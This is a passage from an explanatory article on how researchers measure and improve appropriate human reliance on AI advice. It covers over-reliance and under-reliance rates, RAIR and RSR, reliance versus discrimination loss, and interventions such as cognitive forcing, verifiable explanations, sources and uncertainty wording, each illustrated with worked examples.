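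The over-reliance rate depends on which cases the researcher counts. The AI gave wrong advice 15 times, and the radiologist ended up with its wrong answer in 8 of those cases. On the traditional view, her over-reliance rate is 53%. But in 5 of the 8, she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Excluding those 5 leaves 10 cases, and she gave up a right answer in 3 of them, or 30%. Raees and Papangelis list another formula, which divides the same 3 cases by all 40 disagreements and gives 7.5%.

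The choice can even change which problem looks bigger. The radiologist rejected 12 pieces of correct advice, which is 14% of the 85 the AI gave but 40% of the 30 that contradicted her. Her over-reliance looks far worse than her under-reliance if researchers count all the advice (53% against 14%), but smaller if they count only disagreements (30% against 40%). A paper that reports an "over-reliance rate" without the counts behind it is therefore hard to compare with any other.

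RAIR and RSR can also show what it would take to outperform the AI. Since the radiologist keeps all 55 answers on which both are right, her final score is

55 + 30 × RAIR + 10 × RSR.

The AI scores 85, so she beats it only if

30 × RAIR + 10 × RSR > 30.

The left side is 18 + 7 = 25, so she finishes five points behind. To finish ahead with her RSR still at 70%, she would have to adopt the AI's correct answer in at least 24 of the 30 cases. Beating her own unaided score is much easier, since the left side only has to exceed 10.

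For this radiologist, RAIR has a weight of 30 and RSR a weight of 10. An extra percentage point of RAIR matters three times as much as an extra point of RSR because the AI alone is right three times as often as she alone is. With a weaker AI, the weights could be reversed. Averaging the two scores would weight them equally whatever the AI's accuracy.

Neither of her scores is very precise. Her RSR of 7 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval (a range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from about 40% to 89%, and her RAIR of 18 out of 30 has one from about 42% to 75%. Her RSR is higher than her RAIR, but 100 X-rays are too few to tell whether she is better at resisting wrong advice than at adopting right advice. A participant who never starts out right when the AI is wrong has no RSR.

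Comparing people with different skill levels can also be misleading. An expert's few wrong first answers are likely to be on hard cases, while a novice will get easy ones wrong too. If the novice has a higher RAIR, it may be because correct advice is easier to recognize on easy cases.

### The first experiment with the two scores

Schemmer and colleagues first used RAIR and RSR in their 2023 experiment on hotel reviews, in which about 200 people recruited online judged 16 reviews each. Paid writers had produced the fake reviews, so the researchers knew the right answers. The AI was a simple text classifier that was 86% accurate. The researchers lowered its accuracy to 50% for the experiment by picking four reviews from each of four groups: fake reviews it caught, fake reviews it missed, genuine reviews it passed and genuine reviews it wrongly called fake.

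Participants practised on two reviews with feedback, then completed 16 more without it. For each of the 16, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the advice and could then revise both. They received €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision. The table compares the group that saw only the AI's verdict with the group that also saw highlighted words.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
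|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People in both groups mostly stuck to their first answers, which kept RSR high and RAIR low. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, since simply following it more often would also have reduced RSR significantly. This is plausible, but the small drop in RSR may be real even though it was not statistically significant, because each participant had only about four cases that counted towards each score.

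Accuracy fell by 1.6 points in the group that saw only the verdict and rose by 2.5 points in the other group. The difference between these changes was significant, but neither group reached complementary performance.

The artificial error rate had a large effect on this result. Suppose the group with highlighting had seen ordinary reviews, on which the classifier is right 86% of the time, and had kept the same RAIR and RSR. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, then in 100 reviews both would be right on about 46, only the classifier on 40, only the participant on 8 and neither on 6. The participant would finish with about

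46 + 40 × 38.9% + 8 × 69.5% ≈ 67

right answers. That is 13 more than she would get alone and 19 fewer than the classifier. In the experiment, by contrast, participants gained little from the advice and scored slightly higher than the sampled-down AI.

This calculation assumes that people would treat a better AI in the same way, which is doubtful because they might follow it more often once they noticed that it was usually right. But the calculation still shows why researchers should not present a team's accuracy on selected cases as a forecast of its accuracy at work. RAIR and RSR carry over to real work more easily because each covers only one kind of case, though they too will change if people respond to the AI's error rate.

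### What other researchers measure

Since 2023, many researchers have adopted the two scores. Raees and Papangelis chose the 22 studies in their review from 729 search results, all published since 2018. They included only peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and left out those that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. The table shows how many of the 22 used each score, and its value for the radiologist with 100 X-rays.

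| Score | Studies using it | Radiologist's value |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 13 | 7.5%, 30% or 53%, depending on the formula |
| RAIR | 10 | 60% |
| RSR | 9 | 70% |
| Under-reliance | 8 | 14% or 40%, depending on the cases counted |
| Agreement fraction | 8 | 81% |
| Switch fraction | 7 | 52.5% |
| Accuracy when the two first disagreed | 5 | 62.5% |

More studies measure over-reliance than under-reliance, which can give a one-sided view of an intervention. An interface that makes people reject more advice will almost automatically reduce over-reliance, and only a measure of under-reliance will show whether they also reject more correct advice. Conversely, a study that reports RAIR without RSR can miss over-reliance, since people can reach a RAIR of 100% by accepting all advice.

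The 22 studies have fairly similar designs. Twenty used sequential decisions and four used concurrent ones, with some using both. Fifteen used a real AI and seven a simulated one. The average study had about 309 participants, and 20 studies relied on novices. About half listed the use of laypeople, or of tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, as a limitation. Most of what researchers know about RAIR and RSR therefore comes from members of the public who had to answer before they saw any advice, unlike a radiologist who sees the software's marks as soon as she opens the image.

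### An AI that keeps giving the same answer

Even when two AIs are right equally often, people may rely on them very differently. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied class imbalance, where some outcomes are much more common than others in a model's training data. They built two models to diagnose a cold, influenza or dengue fever from a patient's symptoms. They trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data that was about 90% dengue cases, so the second model diagnosed dengue too often.

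Forty-six people in the United Kingdom judged 60 fictitious patients with each model. For each patient, they gave a first diagnosis, saw the advice and then decided again. The researchers chose 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so both appeared equally accurate. With the balanced model, the average RAIR was 55% and the average RSR was 58%. With the unbalanced model, the average RAIR was 12% and the average RSR was 75%.

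Von Felten and colleagues think that participants noticed the AI leaned towards dengue and stopped following its advice, even when it was right. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, even though the selection for the unbalanced model contained many dengue cases. Someone who believed the instructions had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, but doing so lowered their RAIR whenever the fictitious patient had dengue. Given the information they had, these participants may have reasoned better than their scores suggest.

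Neither score includes cases where the participant and the AI initially agree, or where they disagree but are both wrong. The second can happen because there are three possible diagnoses. For example, the participant might say influenza and the AI dengue when the patient has a cold. Participants therefore had to work through 120 patients, which risked tiring them. To keep them motivated, the researchers promised a bonus of up to £0.50 for accuracy, which they eventually paid to everyone.

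The long series also showed a weakness in using the initial decision as a baseline. As participants worked through the cases with the unbalanced model, they became more likely to choose dengue even before seeing the advice on a new patient. The AI's earlier advice seems to have influenced their first answers, which were meant to show what they thought without it. Researchers can guard against this by collecting some answers before participants see any advice at all, or by comparing their first answers with those of a group that never sees the AI.

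## Finding out whether people rely too much or in the wrong cases

A radiologist may follow her software too often, or she may follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong X-rays. Telling her how accurate the software is might change how often she follows it, but will not show her which images it has misread. RAIR and RSR measure how much right advice she adopts and how much wrong advice she resists, but not how well anyone could have done with the same information. To account for this, Guo and colleagues compare a person's score with that of their rational decision-maker. They then split the shortfall into a part that comes from how often the person follows the AI and a part that comes from which cases they follow it on.

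### Splitting the loss in two

The method treats the person's initial decision and the AI's advice as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. The reliance level is the same as the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer.

The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever party is more accurate overall. The rational benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who chooses between them case by case. The gap between these scores is the value of combining the person and the AI, which is the most anyone could gain by choosing rationally in each case instead of always following the better party.

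The method then gives the rational decision-maker the same reliance level as the participant. If a participant followed the AI in 12 of 20 disagreements, the rational decision-maker must also follow it in 12, but can choose which 12. She ranks the 20 disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is likely to be than the participant's, and accepts the AI's answer in the top 12. Her score is the best anyone could reach at that reliance level.

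The two losses are then

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) / value of combining

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − person's actual score) / value of combining

Dividing the loss by the value of combining puts experiments with different payoffs on one scale. A loss of 50% means the person missed half of what good choices could have added.

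### A hundred disagreements

Suppose a radiologist, Eva, and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI has a 90% chance of being right on each of the 40 sharp images and a 30% chance on each of the 60 blurred ones. Eva ignores image quality and follows the AI on a random 60% of each group.

| Strategy | Right on 40 sharp images | Right on 60 blurred images | Total |
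|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep Eva's first answer | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Follow the AI on sharp images only (benchmark) | 36 | 42 | 78 |
| Follow the AI on all sharp and 20 blurred images (best score at 60%) | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Follow the AI on a random 60% of each group (Eva) | 23.2 | 27.6 | 50.8 |

The value of combining is 78 − 54 = 24, and the right reliance level is 40%. Eva's reliance loss is (78 − 70)/24 = 8/24, or 33%. Her discrimination loss is (70 − 50.8)/24 = 19.2/24, or 80%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because she scores below the baseline. Most of her loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

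Eva over-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, since her reliance level is 60% and the right one is 40%. But following the AI less would not necessarily help her. If she went down to 40% and still chose at random when to follow it, she could expect 49.2 right answers, fewer than now. If she followed the AI every time, she would get 54. The right reliance level is therefore a target for people who can tell when to follow the AI, and others may do better by moving away from it.

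Two levels of reliance that are equally far from the right one can also lower the score by different amounts. At 60% reliance, the best possible score is 8 points below the benchmark, but at 20% it is 16 points below, because rejecting the AI's advice on a sharp image loses 0.8 correct answers on average, while accepting it on a blurred one loses 0.4. The method therefore measures lost payoff instead of the distance between two percentages.

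However, the two losses depend on each other. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because she never chooses which advice to follow. Her whole shortfall counts as reliance loss. An interface that pushed everyone to accept all advice would therefore appear to eliminate discrimination loss, so researchers should report the reliance level alongside the two losses.

### Estimating the benchmark without hindsight

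The example gives the probabilities, but in a real study researchers have to estimate them. This is easy if the cases fall into a few kinds that each occur many times, but hard if every case is a different review or photograph. With only one observation of each case, the estimated probability that the AI is right is always 0 or 1. A benchmark built on these estimates is overfitted, because it simply reproduces the observed answers.

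Overfitting would badly distort Eva's results. If researchers treated each of her 100 X-rays as its own kind of case, the benchmark would rise from 78 to 100, and the right reliance level would rise from 40% to 54%, the share of disagreements in which the AI turned out to be right. The best score at Eva's level would be 94. Her reliance loss would fall to 6/46, or 13%, and her discrimination loss would rise to 43.2/46, or 94%. Researchers would also be judging Eva by outcomes again, which the method was supposed to replace, because they would be blaming her for not foreseeing results that nobody could have foreseen.

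Guo and colleagues use this overfitted figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they use an algorithm to sort similar cases into groups, estimate the probabilities within each group and check them on held-out cases. Adding groups brings the estimate closer to the true benchmark until the groups start to reflect chance patterns in the sample. Too few groups hide real differences. For example, if the algorithm put Eva's sharp and blurred images together, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, the value of combining would be zero and neither loss could be calculated.

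A benchmark can also be too low because participants know something the researchers did not record, for example when a clinician has seen the patient but the data contain only the scan. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes computing the best possible score from the recorded details alone, then again with people's unaided decisions added. If the score rises, those decisions contain information that the records lack, and the benchmark should include them.

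A single reliance level per participant also averages over a session in which the participant may be learning. Raees and Papangelis point out that few studies track how reliance changes over time.

### Three experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, the first of which was Lai and Tan's 2019 study of hotel reviews. Lai and Tan had ranked their interfaces by how accurate people were and by how often they accepted the AI's predictions, which they took as a measure of trust. An interface that showed the prediction together with the AI's accuracy ranked highest on both measures. But *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI was 87% accurate and unaided participants only 51%. With a gap that wide, the ranking may show little more than how close each interface brought people to accepting every prediction.

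A later result supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues calculated in 2025 that highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised participants' accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so they may have helped by making people more likely to follow an AI that was usually right.

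The 2024 reanalysis also found that stating the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell which reviews the AI would judge better than they would, but it is hard to see how, since the figure was the same for every review. The losses are also calculated by dividing by the value of combining, which was very small in this experiment, so minor differences in score become large differences in loss.

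The second experiment, which Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The participants and the AI were about equally accurate alone, and the participants did better with the AI's advice than either did alone. Adding explanations to the advice did not improve overall accuracy further. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

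The reanalysis confirms that participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their scores very little. The best score at their reliance level was close to the benchmark. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss, and although they beat the baseline, they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over it. Making them more sceptical in general would therefore have barely raised their scores. They needed help in spotting the questions that the AI got wrong. The main calculation uses the overfitted upper bound, which would have falsely produced this same pattern in Eva's case. But Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with grouped questions and again found that discrimination was the main problem, which makes the conclusion much more reliable.

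*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training the language model Qwen 3.6 to write explanations that improve people's decisions. People who read its explanations were right 63.7% of the time, more than 8% better than with explanations from models trained by other methods. Accuracy alone can't show whether people had become better at judging when to follow the AI or had followed it more often.

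In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021), laypeople predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the defendant's profile, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. According to the reanalysis, the baseline was slightly higher for people who saw the prediction from the start, so those who first answered without it did better relative to what was possible.

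Guo and colleagues add that answering first reduced reliance loss and slightly increased discrimination loss. In their appendix, they repeat the analysis with grouped cases and state the finding about reliance loss the opposite way, while presenting it as confirmation. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence on whether answering first helps. The results are clearer on the form of the answer. Participants estimated the probability of re-arrest better with the AI's help than without it, but their yes-or-no predictions were about as good either way, so a study that recorded only those predictions would have missed the benefit.

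### How the amount of reliance limits accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how much researchers who have no initial decisions can still learn from the agreement fraction. In a task with two possible answers, it fixes the range within which accuracy must fall:

highest possible accuracy = 100% − |AI accuracy − agreement fraction|

lowest possible accuracy = |AI accuracy + agreement fraction − 100%|

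If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its advice, they may be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which advice they accept. If they choose at random, they can expect to be right 58% of the time.

Relying too little can make complementary performance impossible. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person rejects its advice in 21. At most 10 of those rejections can be correct, so at least 11 are mistakes, and the person must end up less accurate than the AI. Anyone who accepts less than 80% of this AI's advice can't beat it, however skilled they are. Relying too much has no such cut-off, because someone who rejects only three pieces of advice still beats the AI if two of those pieces were wrong.

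The formulas also show why accuracy is a poor guide to how an interface affects reliance. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people agree with half the advice of a 70%-accurate AI and make the right decision 50% of the time. Two new interfaces each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they accept 90%, and all the advice they reject is correct.

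People can reach perfect accuracy only if they agree with the AI exactly as often as it is right, so Schoeffer and colleagues call agreeing less often under-reliance and agreeing more often over-reliance. That rate can be a misleading target for real people. Someone who can't tell when a 70%-accurate AI is wrong does best by accepting all of its advice, which this definition counts as over-reliance.

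Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 at the lowest possible accuracy to 1 at the highest. The score still depends partly on how much advice people accept, as well as on how well they choose which advice to accept. With a 70%-accurate AI, a person who chooses at random scores 0.5 if she accepts half the advice, but 0.3 if she accepts 70% of it. Before comparing two groups, researchers should calculate the score for random choices at the share of advice each group accepted.

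They applied this to an image-classification experiment by Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues (2022). People who answered before seeing the advice agreed with the AI about as often as it was right. People who saw the advice from the start were further from that rate but more accurate. This resembles the main-text version of the re-arrest result, in that the first group relied on the AI by a better amount but chose worse cases in which to rely on it.

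A person can also beat an AI by luck. If the AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and she accepts a random 7 of its answers, she has an 18% chance of beating it. If it is right in 60 of 100 cases and she accepts a random 95 of its answers, the chance is 31%. A narrow win over the AI in a small study therefore doesn't prove that anyone could tell good advice from bad.

Berger and colleagues separate quantity from skill in another way, using a method psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. The method uses only RAIR and the rate at which people adopt wrong advice (100% minus RSR). The gap between the two rates measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and their overall level measures how willing people are to follow advice. Across ten datasets, including the hotel reviews and the re-arrest predictions, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice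 20% of the time.

These people could tell good advice from bad somewhat, but they relied on the AI too little. They and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in about 21 of those. At those rates, people ended up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34, fewer than the 21 they would have got right by always following the AI. The remedy depends on the task. In the hotel study, following the AI more often would have been enough. In a study of book reviews, where people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, Berger and colleagues found that people would have gained much only by getting far better at telling good advice from bad. The method is easier to apply than Guo and colleagues' because it needs no benchmark, but without one it cannot show whether the cases contained clues that people could have used to judge the advice better.

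### When the best answer is neither

The original benchmark allows only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, but sometimes a third answer is better than both. Suppose that half of all patients with a certain injury have a fracture. A physician who has examined one of these patients puts the chance of a fracture at 70%, and an AI that has seen only the X-ray also estimates 70%. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to (7/3) × (7/3), or about 5.4 to 1, so the right estimate is about 84%. The benchmark doesn't allow that estimate because both available answers are 70%, and a method that uses only cases of disagreement would leave this one out.

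In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) remove the restriction. They calculate the best payoff that a rational decision-maker could get from knowing the person's decision, then the best payoff from knowing the AI's prediction as well. The difference is what the AI could add, whatever final answer the person gives. In data on detecting faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available and people's unaided decisions about 15%. The decisions people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so more than half of the useful information in the AI's predictions was missing from them.

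A house-price experiment with 421 people tested whether this measure predicts which model makes the better advisor. Two models had almost the same average error, but one also used two features whose meaning the researchers had disguised from participants. That model could in theory reduce people's error by 4.6 percentage points, and the other by 2.0. The actual reductions were 6.2 and 6.0 points. The model predicted to help more did so, but only by 0.2 points, so the measure is a better guide to what a model could contribute than to how much of that people will use.

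People can also go wrong by counting evidence they share with the AI twice. If the physician had based her 70% on the same X-ray as the AI, its agreement would add nothing, and she would be wrong to move to 84%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake. In the model, the effect of advice is the value of the new information minus a penalty for using it badly. When the person and the AI share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and a stronger one can make them better. When they share most of it, either the person or the AI should decide alone. No experiment has yet tested this mathematical model in this form, but it describes a loss that neither reliance loss nor discrimination loss measures.

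### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Unlike the rational decision-maker, people who use a new model, or an old one for a new task, don't know how accurate it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a perfectly rational person could achieve in that position. Their forecaster knows her own record and how her forecasts relate to the AI's. Her only assumption about the AI's accuracy is that its forecasts have at least some minimum link with the truth. She wants a rule for using the AI's forecasts that is certain to improve on her own if that assumption holds.

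Such a rule always exists if her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. She moves her forecast a little way towards whatever in the AI's forecast she could not have predicted from her own. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the rule exists only when

shared error < minimum link with the truth × share of noise in her own forecasts.

Here shared error is the largest covariance between their errors that she considers possible, and the minimum link is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. The condition is harder to meet when she is a better forecaster, because her forecasts contain less noise. So an expert may be unable to guarantee a gain from an AI that would certainly help a novice.

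Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, people's errors and the models' had a correlation of 0.96 on general forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Telling the model to argue against the obvious view lowered the correlation, but made it negative only for the experiments, and even there the combined forecasts improved only slightly. Later models may share more or fewer errors with people. A participant who largely ignored a model that shares people's errors could show a large reliance loss against a benchmark calculated from the model's accuracy, even though she had no safe way to use its advice.

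## Changing how people rely on advice

Reliance loss and discrimination loss need different remedies. A radiologist who follows her software too often may only need to know how accurate it is and how accurate she is. One who follows it on the wrong images needs information that differs from one X-ray to the next, such as a warning when the software's confidence is low.

If both RAIR and RSR rise, an intervention has helped people tell good advice from bad. If one rises and the other falls, people may only have become warier of the AI or more willing to follow it. If a trial did not record people's initial decisions, the available substitutes are how often they agreed with right advice and how often they agreed with wrong advice.

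### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant for people who accept advice without thinking about it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested it with 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to request the advice, wait for it or answer before seeing it, which gave them time to form their own view.

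When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary interface and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with the ordinary interface and 27% with cognitive forcing. People working without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice.

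Overall accuracy was almost the same with the two interfaces, 56% and 57%. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to about 67% with cognitive forcing. Participants rejected more of both the right and the wrong advice. They probably also became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, since they rejected wrong advice more readily. But right advice was three times as common, so the small loss on it offset most of the gain on wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive influence on appropriate reliance, which is true of this trial only if one ignores overall accuracy.

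The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort, which psychologists call "need for cognition". Among people with a high need for cognition, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% when the AI's advice was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the interface more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction ratings are a poor way to choose between interfaces.

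### Explanations that a person can check

Early studies often found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and some researchers attributed this to fixed biases in human thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued instead that people were making a reasonable choice about effort. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

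They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer earned more money. In the last study, participants put a higher price on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with harder mazes. A fall in over-reliance does not prove that people kept accepting correct advice, but there is good reason to expect they did here, because anyone can trace a correct path to the exit of a maze.

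Fok and Weld turned this idea into a general claim: an explanation helps people outperform both themselves and the AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Without a way to verify it, they can only accept all the advice or ignore it, and neither policy beats the better of the two parties. With a cheap check, they can accept the answers that pass and work out the rest themselves. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time, with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can expect to score

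10% + 90% × 80% = 82%.

So even a very poor AI can help if its answers are easy to verify.

Most explanations in the studies Fok and Weld reviewed describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it. These explanations can lead people to accept a wrong answer because the reasoning seems plausible, or to reject a right answer because the reasoning is bad. Someone who spots bad reasoning still has to solve the problem from scratch.

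Whether people can use an explanation to verify an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the kind of explanation. They can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but they can't confirm whether a critic liked a film from highlighted words in the review. A path drawn through a maze shows people that there is a way out, but if the path runs through a wall, they learn only that this particular route fails. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each of three exits to verify which is nearest. No explanation can verify a prediction that a defendant will offend again, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the person nor the AI can observe.

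Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where explanations allowed verification, the person with the AI always outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three AI advice without explanations achieved it too. The pattern would be more convincing evidence if someone who did not know the results had decided which explanations allowed verification. The tally also counts only complementary performance, so it leaves out smaller gains such as the higher RAIR that Schemmer and colleagues found with highlighted words, although the highlighting did not help people verify the advice.

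### Sources and explanations from language models

A language model usually gives reasons along with its answer, and many products add links to sources. If Fok and Weld are right, links to good sources should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while reasons that people can't check should make them more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. They prepared answers with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024, and showed them to participants as the answers of a fictitious model called Theta.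 Half of these answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as expected from the verification argument. The study did not record first answers, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated, but the results for sources are what one would expect if both had risen.

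Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Participants who opened a source also spent about twice as long on a question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. In an earlier part of the study, where 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, participants clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the main experiment, perhaps because they knew someone was watching.

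A designer may still have reason to show explanations along with sources if the model is right often enough. With Theta right half the time, people scored about 53% with sources alone and 52% with both. But explanations make people more likely to agree with right answers, and a better model gives more right answers. If people behaved the same way with a better model, showing both would give the higher score once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, people would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone.

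Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, Theta's answer was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which is about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed 70% of the time when it contradicted itself, even though they could have refuted the answer from the text on the screen. Since only three questions had this flaw, something else about them may have contributed to the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect such contradictions and highlight them.

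The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. A reference that nobody opens can make a false answer look better researched than it is. For example, the lawyers who submitted six invented court decisions had a reference for each one.

### Stating uncertainty

A model that says how sure it is gives people information about the single case, which is what someone with a discrimination loss needs. People certainly react to such wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), respondents relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's". (All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.)

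Wording that expresses confidence or doubt helps only if it matches how often the model is right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct, which can teach a model to sound sure. When a model expresses the same confidence in every answer, its wording can change how much people rely on it but not which answers they rely on.

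*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of changing a model's advice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult LSAT logic questions, saw advice from GPT-4o (OpenAI's newest model at the time), and answered again. The researchers prepared right and wrong advice for each question and showed each kind about equally often. One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

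| Version of the advice | RAIR | RSR | Right advice adopted minus wrong advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 14 points |
| Answer implied | 58% | 63% | 21 points |

(Their RSR also counts cases where the person and the model were both wrong, because switching would have gained nothing.)

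Highlighting mostly made people more cautious. It raised RSR by 18 points and lowered RAIR by 14, although the drop in RAIR could be due to chance. If both changes are real, highlighting improves people's final scores only when the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of the disagreements where either the person or the AI is right. With a good model, it would lower their scores. The highlighting may also have marked the wrong thing, because a model can give a word a low probability when several other words would have worked just as well, which has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

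Only the disclaimer raised both scores, which is odd because it was the same for every question and so gave no hint about which advice was wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to check the argument, which they could do because a logic question contains everything needed to solve it. The improvement may also be a fluke, since it was barely significant and was one of 36 comparisons, about two of which would reach that level by chance. In a second task, where the same people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, the disclaimer did not clearly improve the balance between the two scores. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

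People may ignore advice that is too much trouble to use. In the jar task, people in the group with implied answers had to do the last step of the calculation themselves to see the AI's estimate, and many apparently kept their own estimate to avoid the arithmetic. If any movement towards the AI's figure counts as reliance, their RSR was higher than that of people who saw the advice unchanged (43% against 15%), but their RAIR was lower (67% against 91%).

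### Asking for a second opinion

A second advisor can also show which cases deserve attention. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions, they agree on 82 and are both right on 81 of those. On the other 18, exactly one is right. Someone who accepts the shared answers and checks only the 18 disagreements will be checking the questions that contain nearly all the errors. But if the two models make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the second opinion only makes her more confident in the first.

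Raees and Papangelis classify two studies as finding that second opinions have a positive influence on appropriate reliance. The switch fractions in *More Isn't Always Better* are not enough to tell whether both RAIR and RSR improved, but they suggest that people would find it hard to reject a wrong answer given by every AI on a panel.

### When a check is worth making

All of these remedies take time, so it makes sense to ask when a check pays for itself. A simple rule is to check if

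chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of checking.

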